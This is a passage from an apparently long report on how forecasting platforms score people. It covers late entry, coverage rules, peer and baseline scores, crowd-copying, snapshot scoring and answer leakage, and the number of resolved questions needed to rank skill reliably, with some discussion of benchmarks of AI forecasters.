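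Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling in missing forecasts with the crowd's, which would give Tom the crowd's errors for 17 weeks. If the crowd had updated as well as Nadia did, the two of them would tie at 0.036, which is the right result for two equally able forecasters. If the crowd had happened to say 5% from the start, Tom would score 0.002 and beat her because of other people's forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen raise the related problem that the rule doesn't reward the people who forecast first and give the crowd its number. They count it as an advantage that a bad crowd forecast worsens the score of everyone who left it uncorrected. The rule also gives people a reason to skip questions on which they expect to do worse than the crowd, but this is mostly harmless.

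Multiplying a raw Brier score by coverage has the same fault as filling empty days with zeros. Tom's 6% coverage makes his already tiny error 18 times smaller. When scores are measured relative to the crowd, multiplying a person's average over their active days by their coverage gives the same result as counting the missed days as 0.

### Dividing by coverage

Metaculus now uses the method in the last row of the table to rank people by peer score. According to its *Medals FAQ*, Metaculus adds up a forecaster's peer scores, counting missed time as 0, and divides by the sum of their coverages. Before 2024 it divided by the number of questions, which "caused some incentives problems".

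Metaculus had explained the problem with a plain average using the example of a forecaster whose peer score averages +20 over 40 questions. They enter a 41st question halfway through and lead the others by the same +20 until it closes. The half they missed counts as 0, so the question gives them +10. Their plain average falls to 810 / 41 = 19.8, although they forecast just as well as before. Dividing by total coverage instead of the number of questions gives 810 / 40.5 = 20. The plain average gave good forecasters a reason to skip interesting questions they found late.

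The new rule removes the penalty for joining late, but also some of the reward for being early. Tom's single week against an inattentive crowd counts as +34, while Nadia's 18 weeks count as +16. However, Tom's week has only one-eighteenth of the weight of a full question, and Metaculus treats anyone with a total coverage below 30 questions as if they had 30, so a few clever late entries can't produce a top record. Even 36 entries like Tom's would raise a 40-question average of +20 by less than a point.

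People can also join a forecasting site late. To deal with this, Metaculus groups questions by when they opened and when they are due to close, with a new group starting each January. Newcomers and veterans then start at the same time, at least on short questions, but someone who joins in 2028 will still be two years late for every five-year question that opened in early 2026.

### How tournaments have filled the gaps

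IARPA's tournaments also used the crowd to score people who joined late. After ACE, the 2011–2015 tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, the agency ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which teams combined human forecasts with algorithms. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes one team's scoring. For each day before a person's first forecast on a question, the team gave that person the median score of their experimental group. If one of the team's forecasting methods produced no forecast on a question, the team scored it as if it had spread its probability evenly over the answers, which means 50% on a yes-or-no question.

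ACE may have worked in the same way. In the discussion of *summary of my participation in the good judgment project*, a Good Judgment Project volunteer recalled that the site showed the group's median Brier score for each question after it closed. That would fit a rule based on the median, but it doesn't prove there was one. The volunteer intended to game the system by picking questions they could forecast well.

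*Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* describes a platform where participants gained points each day for beating the median score and lost points for falling short of it. For days before they started on a question, they received the median score, "for better or worse". The median was worth 0 points, so this is equivalent to the peer-scale rule, and people had a reason to enter as soon as they thought they could do better than most.

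Filling in the crowd's forecast for skipped questions is more generous to weak forecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024) compares AI models' forecasts on sets of 1,000 questions. If a model skips a question taken from a prediction market or forecasting site, the benchmark fills in the crowd's forecast. For questions generated from datasets, it fills in 50%. A model that forecasts worse than the crowd would therefore improve its score by skipping market questions, but would usually lower it by skipping dataset questions. The leading models answer every question, so neither rule affects them.

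Researchers who want one score per person have to decide how to score skipped questions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, treats them as average performance. Someone who beats the average by 0.20 on ten questions and skips the other ninety therefore has an overall lead of 0.02. This keeps people from ranking high because they got lucky on a few questions, but it also lowers the ranking of skilled specialists.

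### Choosing the easy questions

People who join late forecast on easier days, and people who skip questions can choose easier ones. Sempere and Lawsen worked out the incentive to skip questions when a platform ranks people by their average Brier score. Suppose a forecaster's average so far is 0.16, the expected score of an honest 20% forecast. Any question with a true probability between 20% and 80% has an expected score above 0.16, so answering it worsens their average in expectation, even if they know the probability exactly.

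Some questions are certain to worsen a forecaster's average score. If the average is 0.16, a forecast of 45% will worsen it, because the best score that forecast can get is 0.45² = 0.20, when the answer is No. In general, any forecast between b and 1 − b will worsen an average of b², whatever the outcome.

| Average Brier score so far | Probabilities that make it worse in expectation | Forecasts that make it worse whatever happens |
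|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 30% to 70% | 46% to 54% |
| 0.16 | 20% to 80% | 40% to 60% |
| 0.09 | 10% to 90% | 30% to 70% |
| 0.05 | 5% to 95% | 22% to 78% |

The better a forecaster's average score, the more questions they should avoid to protect it. The same reasoning applies to when they join a question. A forecaster with an average of 0.16 should stay out of the 18-week question when it opens at 30% and join seven weeks later, when the honest forecast has dropped just below 20%.

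A good average score can hide poor forecasting. If someone gives each of 100 possible AI breakthroughs a 1% chance and two happen, that is twice as many as they predicted, but their average Brier score is still about 0.02. A forecaster who wants to protect such a score will avoid questions where the evidence is evenly balanced, which are the ones planners most need help with.

Comparing people with the crowd reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. To protect their average lead over the crowd, a forecaster should enter only questions on which they expect a bigger lead. Sempere and Lawsen give an example in which the crowd says 5% and one person knows for certain that the answer is No. Saying 0% beats the crowd by 0.0025, or by 0.005 if the score counts both answers. They observe that good forecasters average a lead of 0.05 or more, so a good forecaster who knows the answer would have a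 better average if they didn't forecast. Peer scores have the same problem. Someone with an average of +20 over 40 questions who adds a fully covered question at +5 drops to 19.6, even though their forecast improved the crowd's.

Metaculus has considered letting people exclude a question from their peer average if they say so before their first forecast on it. They could then contribute in areas they know less well without risking their rank, but the ranking would openly depend on which questions each person chose to include.

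Exam boards face a similar problem when candidates take different exams. They use item response theory, a set of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of every question and the ability of every candidate together. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* proposes a model of this kind for forecasters, arguing that the usual measures don't capture the timing of forecasts as intended. Such a model needs many people who answer overlapping sets of questions, which is easier to arrange in a tournament than on an open site.

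Adding up relative scores removes the incentive to skip questions, because beating the crowd by any margin increases the total. BenRoesch made this point about the platforms Cultivate Labs runs, and added that getting people to forecast at all had been a much bigger problem for them than which questions people chose.

### Copying the crowd

Total scores, by contrast, encourage people to forecast on as many questions as possible, because each one can add points and there is no average to lower. The quickest way to do that is to copy the crowd's forecasts.

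Scoring people by their average lead over others rewards people who do nothing but copy. In the earlier example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 40%. If a fourth person copies the middle forecast without reading the question, their peer score is +3.9 if the answer is Yes and +9.6 if it is No. Both scores are positive because the log score drops so steeply for the forecast furthest from the truth that the average of the three scores is worse than the middle forecast's score. Metaculus says its community prediction has a positive peer score for a similar reason, because it is better than most of the forecasts that go into it.

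Sempere and Lawsen proved that, under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports the crowd's average forecast always does at least as well as the average forecaster, so entering it is better than leaving the question blank. BenRoesch replied that on Cultivate's platforms copying the crowd gives the same result as not forecasting. Both are right because they are describing different formulas. Sempere and Lawsen subtract the mean of the other people's scores, while Cultivate subtracts the median score, and on a yes-or-no question the median forecast earns the median score.

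### The dispute over Metaculus points

Until late 2023, Metaculus ranked people mainly by a running total called Metaculus points. It combined something like today's baseline score with something like today's peer score, and the peer part counted for more on questions with more forecasters. Under Metaculus's published formula, the peer part counted about 4.4 times as much on a question with 400 forecasters as on one with 20.

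In February 2021 Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote a weekly review of the pandemic, joined the site to forecast whether Johnson & Johnson's vaccine would get emergency authorization in the United States. He thought the crowd's 90% was far too low, but he gave up after looking at the points on offer, writing in *covid 2 11 as expected* that "Everything's made up and the points don't matter". Ross Rheingans-Yoo set out the objection in more detail, and Scott Alexander summarized the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

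Nobody in the dispute denied that the points were proper. The critics objected that people can use a proper scoring rule to decide what number to enter once they have chosen to forecast, but not to decide whether to forecast or how hard to think first. On some questions, even a forecast that was as wrong as possible earned points. As Alexander put it, a person who spent one second on each of a thousand questions, entering random numbers, would get more points than someone who spent an hour researching one. On PredictIt, a real-money market, the same person would lose a lot of money.

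Aguirre (2021), the founder of Metaculus, responded in *A Primer on the Metaculus Scoring Rule*. By Alexander's account, Aguirre argued that the site becomes more useful as people make more forecasts, so it should award a few points for each one, and that careful forecasts still earned many more. Anyone who wanted points without effort would do best to copy the crowd's forecast, which leaves that forecast unchanged. Alexander found this reassuring, but still felt less inclined to take part when careful guesses earned fewer points than the dull strategy of copying.

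Aguirre's defence works for a crowd forecast at one moment. It is weaker over time, because the copiers' stale forecasts slow the crowd's response to news. The defence also doesn't help anyone using the leaderboard to find good forecasters. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, then in the site's top 50, thought mindlessly copying the median could take a new user into the top 100 within a few months. They also found that at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the community prediction.

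### What replaced the points

In November 2023 Metaculus split the points into two rankings. The Baseline Accuracy leaderboard adds up baseline scores, which rewards effort and volume. The Peer Accuracy leaderboard averages peer scores, for people who prefer to study a few questions closely. Metaculus had also been comparing people with the community prediction, but dropped that because most forecasters got negative scores, which discouraged them from entering tournaments.

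A reader asked whether someone could collect endless baseline points by copying the crowd. Metaculus agreed that copying it at all times would earn a high Baseline Accuracy score, and said it would watch for this. If the crowd gives a well-calibrated 5% to each of a hundred by-date questions, a person who copies it from the first day can expect about 7,100 points. An expert who knows the answers to ten questions for certain can get at most 1,000 from them.

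The main defence against copying the crowd is to hide its forecast for a while after a question opens. Metaculus usually does this for two or three days, though in some tournaments it lasts weeks. People who want credit for the hidden period have to make their own forecasts. But three days are less than 0.1% of a ten-year question about AI, so a copier who waits loses almost no coverage. Metaculus can therefore make the hidden period count for more of the coverage, up to all of it. If it counts for half, someone who misses it can't get more than 50% coverage, however long they forecast afterwards.

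In tournaments before March 2024, Metaculus raised e to the power of each person's total score relative to the crowd, multiplied the result by their average coverage, and shared out the prize money in proportion. Someone who matched the crowd on every question from the start would have a total of 0 and a coverage of 100%, which gives e⁰ × 1 = 1. Someone who beat the crowd by a total of 0.5 but covered only half the tournament would get e^0.5 × 0.5 = 0.82. With half coverage, a forecaster needed a total of 0.69 to reach 1. The rule counted lateness twice, since the missed days had already added nothing to the total.

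The rule that replaced it in March 2024 drops the separate coverage term. Metaculus adds up each person's peer scores, counting 0 for any question they skip, and divides the prizes in proportion to the square of the total. Anyone whose total is negative gets nothing. Organizers can reduce the weight of questions whose answers are likely to be correlated, such as questions about several deadlines for one event.

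Squaring total scores strongly favours people who forecast early and on everything. If two people both average +10, one on all 40 questions and the other on 20 of them, their totals are 400 and 200, so the first gets four times as much prize money even though they forecast equally well. Squaring also gives people some reason to gamble, because a certain total of 100 squares to 10,000, while an even chance of 0 or 200 has an average square of 20,000. With many independent questions, no single gamble changes the total much, and Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" in that case.

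The rule still doesn't separate knowledge from diligence. Suppose someone copies the crowd on all 40 questions and averages +4, while a specialist in AI hardware averages +30 on the five questions about chips and skips the rest. Their totals are 160 and 150, so the copier gets slightly more money. A reader deciding whom to ask about chips would do better to compare the two on those five questions alone.

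### When news comes in jumps

Joining late affects scores most when one event settles much of the uncertainty. Suppose a platform asks whether any AI model will pass a certain benchmark by the end of the year, and a leading company is due to release its next model at the end of June. Until then the honest forecast is 40%. It then rises to 95% if the new model is strong or falls to 5% if the model is weak. The expected Brier score of an honest forecast is 0.24 the day before the release and 0.05 the day after.

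The next table compares this with a question on which the same amount of information arrives gradually. Both forecasters are honest and always up to date, and the platform ignores the days before each one joined.

| Expected average Brier score | One jump at the end of June | Steady news all year |
|---|---|---|
| Joins in January | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Joins in July | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With steady news, joining halfway cuts the expected error by a third. With a jump, it cuts it by two-thirds.

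Coverage can't correct for this because it counts days equally, and some days are harder to forecast than others. Someone who forecasts only from January to June and someone who forecasts only from July to December each cover half the year, but the first person faces nearly all the uncertainty.

Scores relative to the crowd handle jumps better, since they compare people on the same day. But many people don't update on the day of a release. If the new model is strong and most of the standing forecasts are still at 40%, a newcomer who reads the announcement and enters 95% gains peer score at an expected rate of +70 until the others catch up. Someone who had said 55% all spring, partly anticipating the release, would have been gaining at a rate of about +29. If missed days count as 0, the earlier forecaster usually ends up well ahead, because their smaller lead lasted for months. If the platform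 divides by coverage and the question resolves within days of the release, the newcomer gets the better score on that question, though that score carries little weight.

An announcement on 8 September 2026 changed what forecasters had to judge on questions about the Millennium Prize problems. Before it, they had to judge how fast AI was improving at mathematics, while someone who joined on 9 September mainly had to judge how the Clay Mathematics Institute would apply its rules. Only the forecasts from before the announcement are much use for choosing people to ask about the next breakthrough. A platform can isolate them by scoring each person's forecast as it stood on a date fixed in advance.

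## Do time-weighted scores measure judgement or frequent updating?

Such a snapshot separates how good a forecast was when someone made it from how well they kept it up to date, whereas a time average combines the two. This matters to anyone who uses a forecaster's record to decide whom to hire or whose forecasts to trust.

### Equal judgement, unequal scores

In the 18-week question from earlier, the company has a 2% chance each week of releasing its AI model. Nadia starts at 30% and lowers her forecast every week, to 17% halfway through and 2% in the last week. Ivan understands the question just as well and also starts at 30%, but he has a busy job and never updates. Greta is a worse judge. She thinks the weekly chance is 4%, so she starts at 52%, but she updates every week like Nadia. The table gives their baseline scores. The first three rows use the planned-time average, and the last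 two average over all possible outcomes.

| | Nadia | Ivan | Greta |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release by the deadline | +72 | +49 | +44 |
| Release in week 9 | −52 | −37 | −11 |
| Expected score, whole question | +31 | +23 | +24 |
| Expected score, first day's forecast only | +11 | +11 | −2 |

Nadia can expect to score 8 points more than Ivan on each question like this one, although they gave the same forecast on the first day. Greta can expect to finish just ahead of Ivan, although 50% would have been a better opening forecast than hers. If the company doesn't release the model, Nadia's average Brier score is 0.036 and Ivan's is 0.090.

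Lowering a forecast can hurt a forecaster's score. If the release comes in week 9, Nadia loses more than Ivan because she had moved further from the right answer. Her habit improves her score on average because the weekly decline matches the real risk.

### The case for each side

Platforms have a good reason to reward Nadia. Metaculus uses time averages because they encourage updating and because it wants accurate forecasts on any given day. Someone who opens the question at the start of week 17 should see about 4%, and Ivan's 30% would mislead them. Keeping up also takes skill, since a forecaster has to notice which news matters and work out how far to move their forecast.

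Critics reply that such a score mixes diligence with judgement, and that an employer can buy diligence. If a company paid Ivan to look at his forecasts once a week, he would match Nadia. Paying Greta wouldn't help, because she already updates every week, yet the leaderboard puts her above Ivan. Metaculus concedes in its account of its scoring that people without time to update may score badly for that reason alone, which makes good judgement harder to measure and reward.

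Whether a time-weighted score is useful depends on what the record is for. If forecasters will have the same spare time and incentives as they had on the platform, the score is a sensible guide to what they will deliver. It is a poor guide if the job will change how hard they work, or if the buyer wants a single estimate. Planners who ask about AI in 2040 often want a single estimate, so the quality of people's first forecasts matters more to them than it does in a leaderboard ranking.

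A buyer could compare two people only on days when both entered a new forecast, which would be fair to Ivan. But he made one forecast in 18 weeks, so there would be almost nothing to compare.

Since the start of 2025, according to Metaculus (2025), forecasters have been able to withdraw a forecast they don't want to keep updating. They keep the scores they have already earned and get 0 from then on. Against a crowd that updates as well as Nadia, Ivan's abandoned 30% forecast has an expected peer score of about −6, so withdrawing early avoids that loss. But withdrawing after a week lowers his expected baseline score from +23 to less than +1, so he still does better on the Baseline Accuracy leaderboard by leaving an outdated forecast in place.

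Prediction markets don't have this problem. If Ivan sells Yes at 50 cents because he believes the chance is 30%, and the price drifts down to 10 cents over the following weeks, he has made 40 cents a share without trading again. His profit depends on his judgement on the day he traded and on finding someone willing to trade at the wrong price.

### Do accurate forecasters update more often?

The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 of its volunteers, who forecast on 481 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves and compared updating habits on one half with accuracy on the other, so that a lucky question could not affect both measurements.

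The average volunteer made only two forecasts per question. Those who updated more often were more accurate, as were those who changed their forecasts by smaller amounts. On a Brier scale from 0 to 2, a typical untrained volunteer would score 0.36. Someone who made 2.8 forecasts per question instead of 1.7 would score 0.33, as would someone whose average change was 10 percentage points instead of 20.

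The two habits helped at different times. For each habit, the next table shows how many standard deviations the accuracy score improved per standard deviation increase in the habit.

| Habit | First forecast on a question | Last forecast on a question |
|---|---|---|
| Updating more often | no clear difference | 0.18 better |
| Making smaller changes | 0.12 better | 0.04 better |

People who updated often made first forecasts that were no better than anyone else's. This supports the critics, because a time average rewards frequent updaters for something their first forecasts don't show. The last column also exaggerates their advantage, because their last forecasts tend to come later, when the question is easier. When Atanasov and colleagues compared individual forecasts and allowed for when people made them, frequent updaters were still better, by about 0.11 standard deviations. Forecasts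 made at the end of a question were 0.73 standard deviations better than those made at the beginning.

Frequent updaters also logged in more, clicked on more news links and knew more about politics. People who made small changes to their forecasts showed no sign of working harder, but they did better on tests of reasoning. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that small changes are mostly a sign of an accurate first forecast, because someone who begins near the right number has little to correct.

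Copying the habit of making small changes wouldn't help. In a simulation, shrinking every forecaster's changes by up to 30% made the final forecasts up to 4% worse. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger improved the forecasts by only 0.3%.

By-date questions could explain some of these results. About 73% of the questions depended on timing and ended with nothing having changed, so anyone who kept lowering their forecast would have scored better. But frequent updaters had a similar advantage on the other questions, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation, although only 165 people had answered enough of those questions to be included.

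Updating more also seems to help less for people who already update often. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question after the project promoted them. Among 175 of them, the link between frequency and accuracy was weaker and could have been chance (p = 0.12), while small changes were still associated with better scores (p = 0.004).

Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in fields where large shifts are common, such as sport or drug trials. AI may be such a field. When a new model settles a benchmark question, the right response is one large change, and a forecaster who moves five points at a time is updating too slowly.

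The later *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* examined 47,548 forecasts on PredictionBook, a site with no prizes or rankings, and found that updating was not associated with better Brier scores. But one person had made a third of the updates and three people had made half, so the result is weak evidence about forecasters in general. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) looked for signs of skill that can be seen before anyone makes a forecast. In two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, accuracy was consistently predicted by intelligence tests taken beforehand, whose scores can't depend on how often someone logs in to update.

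AI forecasters can revise as often as their owners will pay for. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) recorded an AI agent's probability at successive stages of a single research session. On 229 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark, the agent's average Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160, with little change over the last quarter of the session. The agent made these gains by doing more research, with no calendar time passing. A time-weighted contest between such systems would also reward the owners who ran them most often.

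The right amount of updating is hard to determine because nobody can observe the true probability on a given day. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses shifts in human crowd forecasts as its standard, on the grounds that crowds move in the right direction when news arrives. But crowds adjust slowly to announcements, so a model that responded fully on the first day could appear to have overreacted.

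### Scoring a single moment

A snapshot score applies the usual formula to the forecast standing at one moment, so it ignores updating. Metaculus calls this a spot score and normally takes it when the hidden period ends and the crowd's forecast appears. Forecasters get full coverage if they have a forecast standing then and none if they don't. In the example, Nadia and Ivan would tie and Greta would fall behind them, which ranks their judgement correctly.

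When discussing possible changes, Metaculus suggested a leaderboard built on these scores. It would reward judgement without requiring people to follow the news or giving an advantage to those who seek out neglected questions. But nobody would have a reason to come back, so a platform that used only this score would soon have a crowd forecast made up of old opinions. People would also have just two or three days to research a question, and would score nothing if they were on holiday that week.

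Metaculus also considered taking the snapshot when 10% of a question's life has passed. This gives people more time to forecast, but the crowd's forecast may be visible by then, so they can copy it. It also works badly for long questions about AI, which may resolve before the snapshot. On the imagined 2040 version of the Millennium question, the 10% mark would fall in about March 2027, six months after the question resolved, so no forecast would have counted.

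Scott Alexander's annual forecasting contest collects everyone's answers soon after it opens and scores only those. Nobody can gain by joining late or checking the news daily, and the format suits people with little time. The 2025 contest had attracted more than 3,000 forecasters by early February, double the previous year's number. The format can't measure how well people update their forecasts in response to events later in the year.

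LEAP's surveys work in nearly the same way, although the window for answering can be long. The survey with the Millennium question was open for four weeks, so the last people to answer had four more weeks of news than the first.

Metaculus also uses snapshots to score AI forecasters, ranking the bots in its FutureEval tournaments by their total spot peer scores. In the tournament that ran from January to April 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and nine of them finished above every bot. More frequent updating can't explain their lead, because a spot score counts only one forecast per question. The best bots' combined forecast beat every individual bot, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the professionals'.

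A platform can recover some of what a single snapshot loses by announcing several snapshot dates at the start. If the 18-week question had snapshots on the first day and after six and twelve weeks, Ivan would need to return only twice to get the same score as Nadia. The score would still be proper, because it is a time average with all its weight on three days chosen in advance. It would also show how people respond to news that arrives between two of the dates.

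### Forecasts that decline automatically

The platform could also update Ivan's forecast for him. If he entered 30%, it would lower his forecast to 16% halfway through and 2% in the last week, assuming the same risk every week. His time-weighted score would then be almost identical to Nadia's.

The assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose the company has said it will decide on the release in the final week, so an earlier release is impossible. The right forecast stays at 30% until then, but the automatic forecast will have dropped to 2%. If the company does release, Ivan's baseline score for that week will be −467 instead of −74.

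Asking for a spread of dates avoids this, because the forecaster supplies the timing. If F(t) is the chance they gave the event of happening by time t, and it hasn't happened by then, their forecast for a deadline D becomes

(F(D) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

Someone who gave an event a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2028 and a 40% chance by the end of 2030 would, if it had not happened by 1 January 2029, have a standing forecast of 15/75 = 20% for the 2030 deadline. Forecasters have to think harder at the start, but they no longer have to log in just because time has passed.

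Neither version responds to news, and both can make a neglected forecast look up to date. A reader who sees 2% in the final week can't tell whether Ivan checked the question recently or forgot about it months ago. If the platform chooses the rate of decline, the score also stops measuring whether forecasters understand how time affects a by-date question. Greta might understand this better than Ivan, but both would get full credit for it.

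### Dates counted back from the answer

The snapshot date has to be set before anyone knows how the question will end. On a by-date question, a date counted back a week or a month from resolution reveals part of the answer.

Suppose the platform scores the forecast that stood at the start of the week in which the 18-week question resolved. During the first 17 weeks, a forecast can count only if the company releases the model that week, since the question can't resolve No until the deadline. The best strategy is therefore to report 100% for 17 weeks and an honest 2% in the last. Its expected Brier score is 0.01, compared with 0.21 for Nadia's honest forecasts. The rule favours people who give high numbers even if nobody tries to exploit it.

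Counting back from the planned deadline is safe because everybody knows that date from the start. A snapshot four weeks before the deadline leaves out questions that have already resolved, and does so for all forecasters alike. The drawback is that it leaves out early surprises.

Metaculus restricts retroactive closure, in which moderators move a question's closing date back to before the event once the answer is known. Forecasters often like this because it keeps an early resolution from reducing their points. Metaculus allows it only when the timing of the event was unknown and had no effect on the outcome, which rules out most questions about AI breakthroughs.

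A platform's apparent accuracy also depends on when its forecasts are evaluated. For questions that had resolved by mid-March 2023, Metaculus's public track record gave the community prediction a Brier score of about 0.126 averaged over all times, but about 0.092 at resolution on the same questions. The lower figure, which the page showed by default, counts only each question's final forecast, when people usually know most, so it is little help in judging how far to trust a forecast with years still to run.

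Researchers who test language models on past questions must choose the forecast dates, and their choice can leak the answer in the same way. Suppose that, in a set of ten-month questions, some resolve Yes after two months and all the others resolve No at the end. If the researchers ask for a forecast halfway between each question's opening and its resolution, they will ask after one month about every Yes and after five months about every No. A model trained on such a set could learn to answer from the date alone. Asking about every question after one month would remove the clue.

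The choice of questions can leak answers too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examined a dataset of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A model that knows its answers will be marked in 2024 can infer that the answer is Yes, because No couldn't be confirmed until 2036. The paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way. It recommends keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, which has the same effect as Lehmann's deadline filter.

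The forecast date also has to be later than anything the model learned in training. Paleka and colleagues found that developers' published knowledge cutoffs are unreliable. When they told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023. It may have guessed, since in October newspapers were already discussing a visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend setting forecast dates a few months after the stated cutoff or, more safely, after the model's release.

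## How many resolved questions does it take to tell skill from luck?

Even with fair scores and fair dates, a weak forecaster can by luck have a better record than a good one. Suppose a platform asks about events that each have a 30% chance of happening. One forecaster says 30% every time and another says 40%. After five independent questions, the one who says 40% has the better average Brier score about 47% of the time. After 20 questions the chance is still 23%, and after 100 it is 12%.

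### How stable is accuracy?

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found that individual forecasting skill was "surprisingly consistent over time". They studied 743 people from the Good Judgment Project, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 geopolitical events over two years. The finding is evidence against the view, held by some scholars, that success at political forecasting is mostly luck because accurate forecasts are cases where events happened to match what somebody already believed. If that were true, people's accuracy on one set of questions would not help predict their accuracy on another.

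About 70% of the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years. If their early success had been only luck, they would have fallen back towards the average. But the project also put them in elite teams, and Mellers and colleagues note that teamwork itself improves accuracy, so their later scores reflect both their skill and the benefit of working in those teams.

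Volunteers who worked alone provide a cleaner test. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) used the same 515 volunteers as the study of updating habits and again split each person's questions at random into halves of about 21. The correlation between people's accuracy on the two halves was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Rankings were less stable from one season to the next, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.44. In the project's prediction markets, which ranked people by earnings, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18.

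If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.74 means the forecaster with the better record on one set of questions has about a 77% chance of doing better on the next set. At 0.45, the chance is about 65%.

Atanasov and Himmelstein conclude that assessments of skill become less reliable with time. Comparing scores on random halves of a question set may also exaggerate skill, because both halves come from the same months and a forecaster whose general outlook happened to suit that period will look good on both. If an analyst randomly split a set of AI questions from 2026, anyone who had expected fast progress would probably do well on both halves. The correlation between seasons is the better guide for a buyer who wants good forecasts next year.

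Some of the stability also comes from diligence. In the same data, the correlation between halves was 0.68 for people's first forecasts on each question, 0.83 for their last forecasts, and 0.98 for how often they updated.

### How many questions a ranking needs

If luck on one question is independent of luck on another, test theory provides a formula for the expected correlation between two records of n questions each:

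n / (n + k)

Here k is the number of questions at which skill and luck contribute equally to the differences between people's average scores. With a correlation of 0.74 and about 21.5 questions in each half, k is about 7.6. A correlation of 0.8 then takes about 30 questions (4k), and 0.9 takes about 70 (9k).

The table repeats this for the two seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Himmelstein and colleagues compared people's accuracy on the half of the questions that resolved first with their accuracy on the half that resolved later.

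| Forecasters | Correlation between halves | Average questions per person in each half | Questions needed for 0.8 | Questions needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | 0.74 | 21.5 | 30 | 70 |
| Hybrid competition, volunteers | 0.36 | 7 | 50 | 110 |
| Hybrid competition, paid online workers | 0.54 | 27.5 | 90 | 210 |

These estimates are rough because the formula uses the average number of questions per person, and some people answered many more than others. They suggest that a reliable ranking takes roughly 30 to 200 independent questions per person. Geopolitical tournaments can reach that range in a year because their questions typically resolve within a few months. A platform that asks about AI milestones by 2030 may wait years before it can fairly score its first dozen questions.

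### Is past accuracy the best guide?

Atanasov and Himmelstein also compared past accuracy with other ways of spotting good forecasters. The table below shows how strongly each measure correlated with accuracy on questions other than those used to calculate it. The table omits plus and minus signs, so a higher number means a better predictor.

| Guide to skill | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
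| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness of first forecasts to the crowd's | 0.52 |
| Making small changes when updating | 0.45 |
| Updating often | 0.32 |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 |
| Questionnaire on open-mindedness | 0.10 |
| Having an advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself an expert | 0.00 |

Past accuracy is the best guide to a forecaster's skill, and credentials and self-assessment are almost useless. When no questions have resolved, the best substitute is closeness to the crowd's forecasts. But Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that this measure may miss accurate forecasters with unusual views, whom a buyer of forecasts most needs if the crowd is wrong about AI.

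Tests are most useful before many questions have resolved. In the Hybrid competition, past performance predicted later accuracy better than test results did after as few as 20 questions had resolved. Among the volunteers, though, the number of forecasts people had made was at first the most informative part of their past performance. Their estimated skill became the better predictor only after about 40 questions.

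A newer, short test from the Forecasting Research Institute may do better. It predicts more than 60% of the variation in forecasting performance elsewhere, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. That would make it useful for AI forecasting, because organizers could test people years before their long-range questions resolve.

### When people answer different questions

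Counting resolved questions isn't enough to compare forecasters if some questions are harder than others. Suppose Sara answers questions 1 and 2 with Brier scores of 0.05 and 0.25, and Leo answers questions 2 and 3 with scores of 0.20 and 0.40. Sara's average is 0.15 and Leo's is 0.30, but Leo did better on question 2, the only one they both answered.

Peer scores deal with this by comparing people only with others who answered the same question. The Good Judgment researchers used a similar method, called standardizing. They subtracted the group's average score on a question from each person's score, then divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's scores were. If the average on question 3 was 0.50 and the standard deviation was 0.10, Leo's 0.40 counts as one standard deviation better than average. Both methods still depend on who else answered, because beating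 a weak group earns as much as beating a strong one by the same margin.

A statistical model can avoid this by estimating difficulty and skill together. The simplest version treats each score as the sum of question difficulty, forecaster skill and luck, and finds the difficulties and skills that best fit all the scores. With only Sara and Leo, it would put Leo 0.05 ahead and attribute the rest of the gap to question 1 being easy and question 3 being hard. With hundreds of forecasters, it can compare two people who answered none of the same questions by using others who share questions with both.

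*ForecastBench* adjusts its Brier scores for question difficulty. It gives every AI model in a round the same questions, so raw scores are comparable within the round. But it issues a new set every two weeks, and a model that faces an easy set would have a better raw score than an equally good one that faces a hard set.

Himmelstein and colleagues used a more detailed model, adapted from earlier work by Merkle and others, which also allows for when people forecast:

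accuracy = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−b₂t) + λθ + luck

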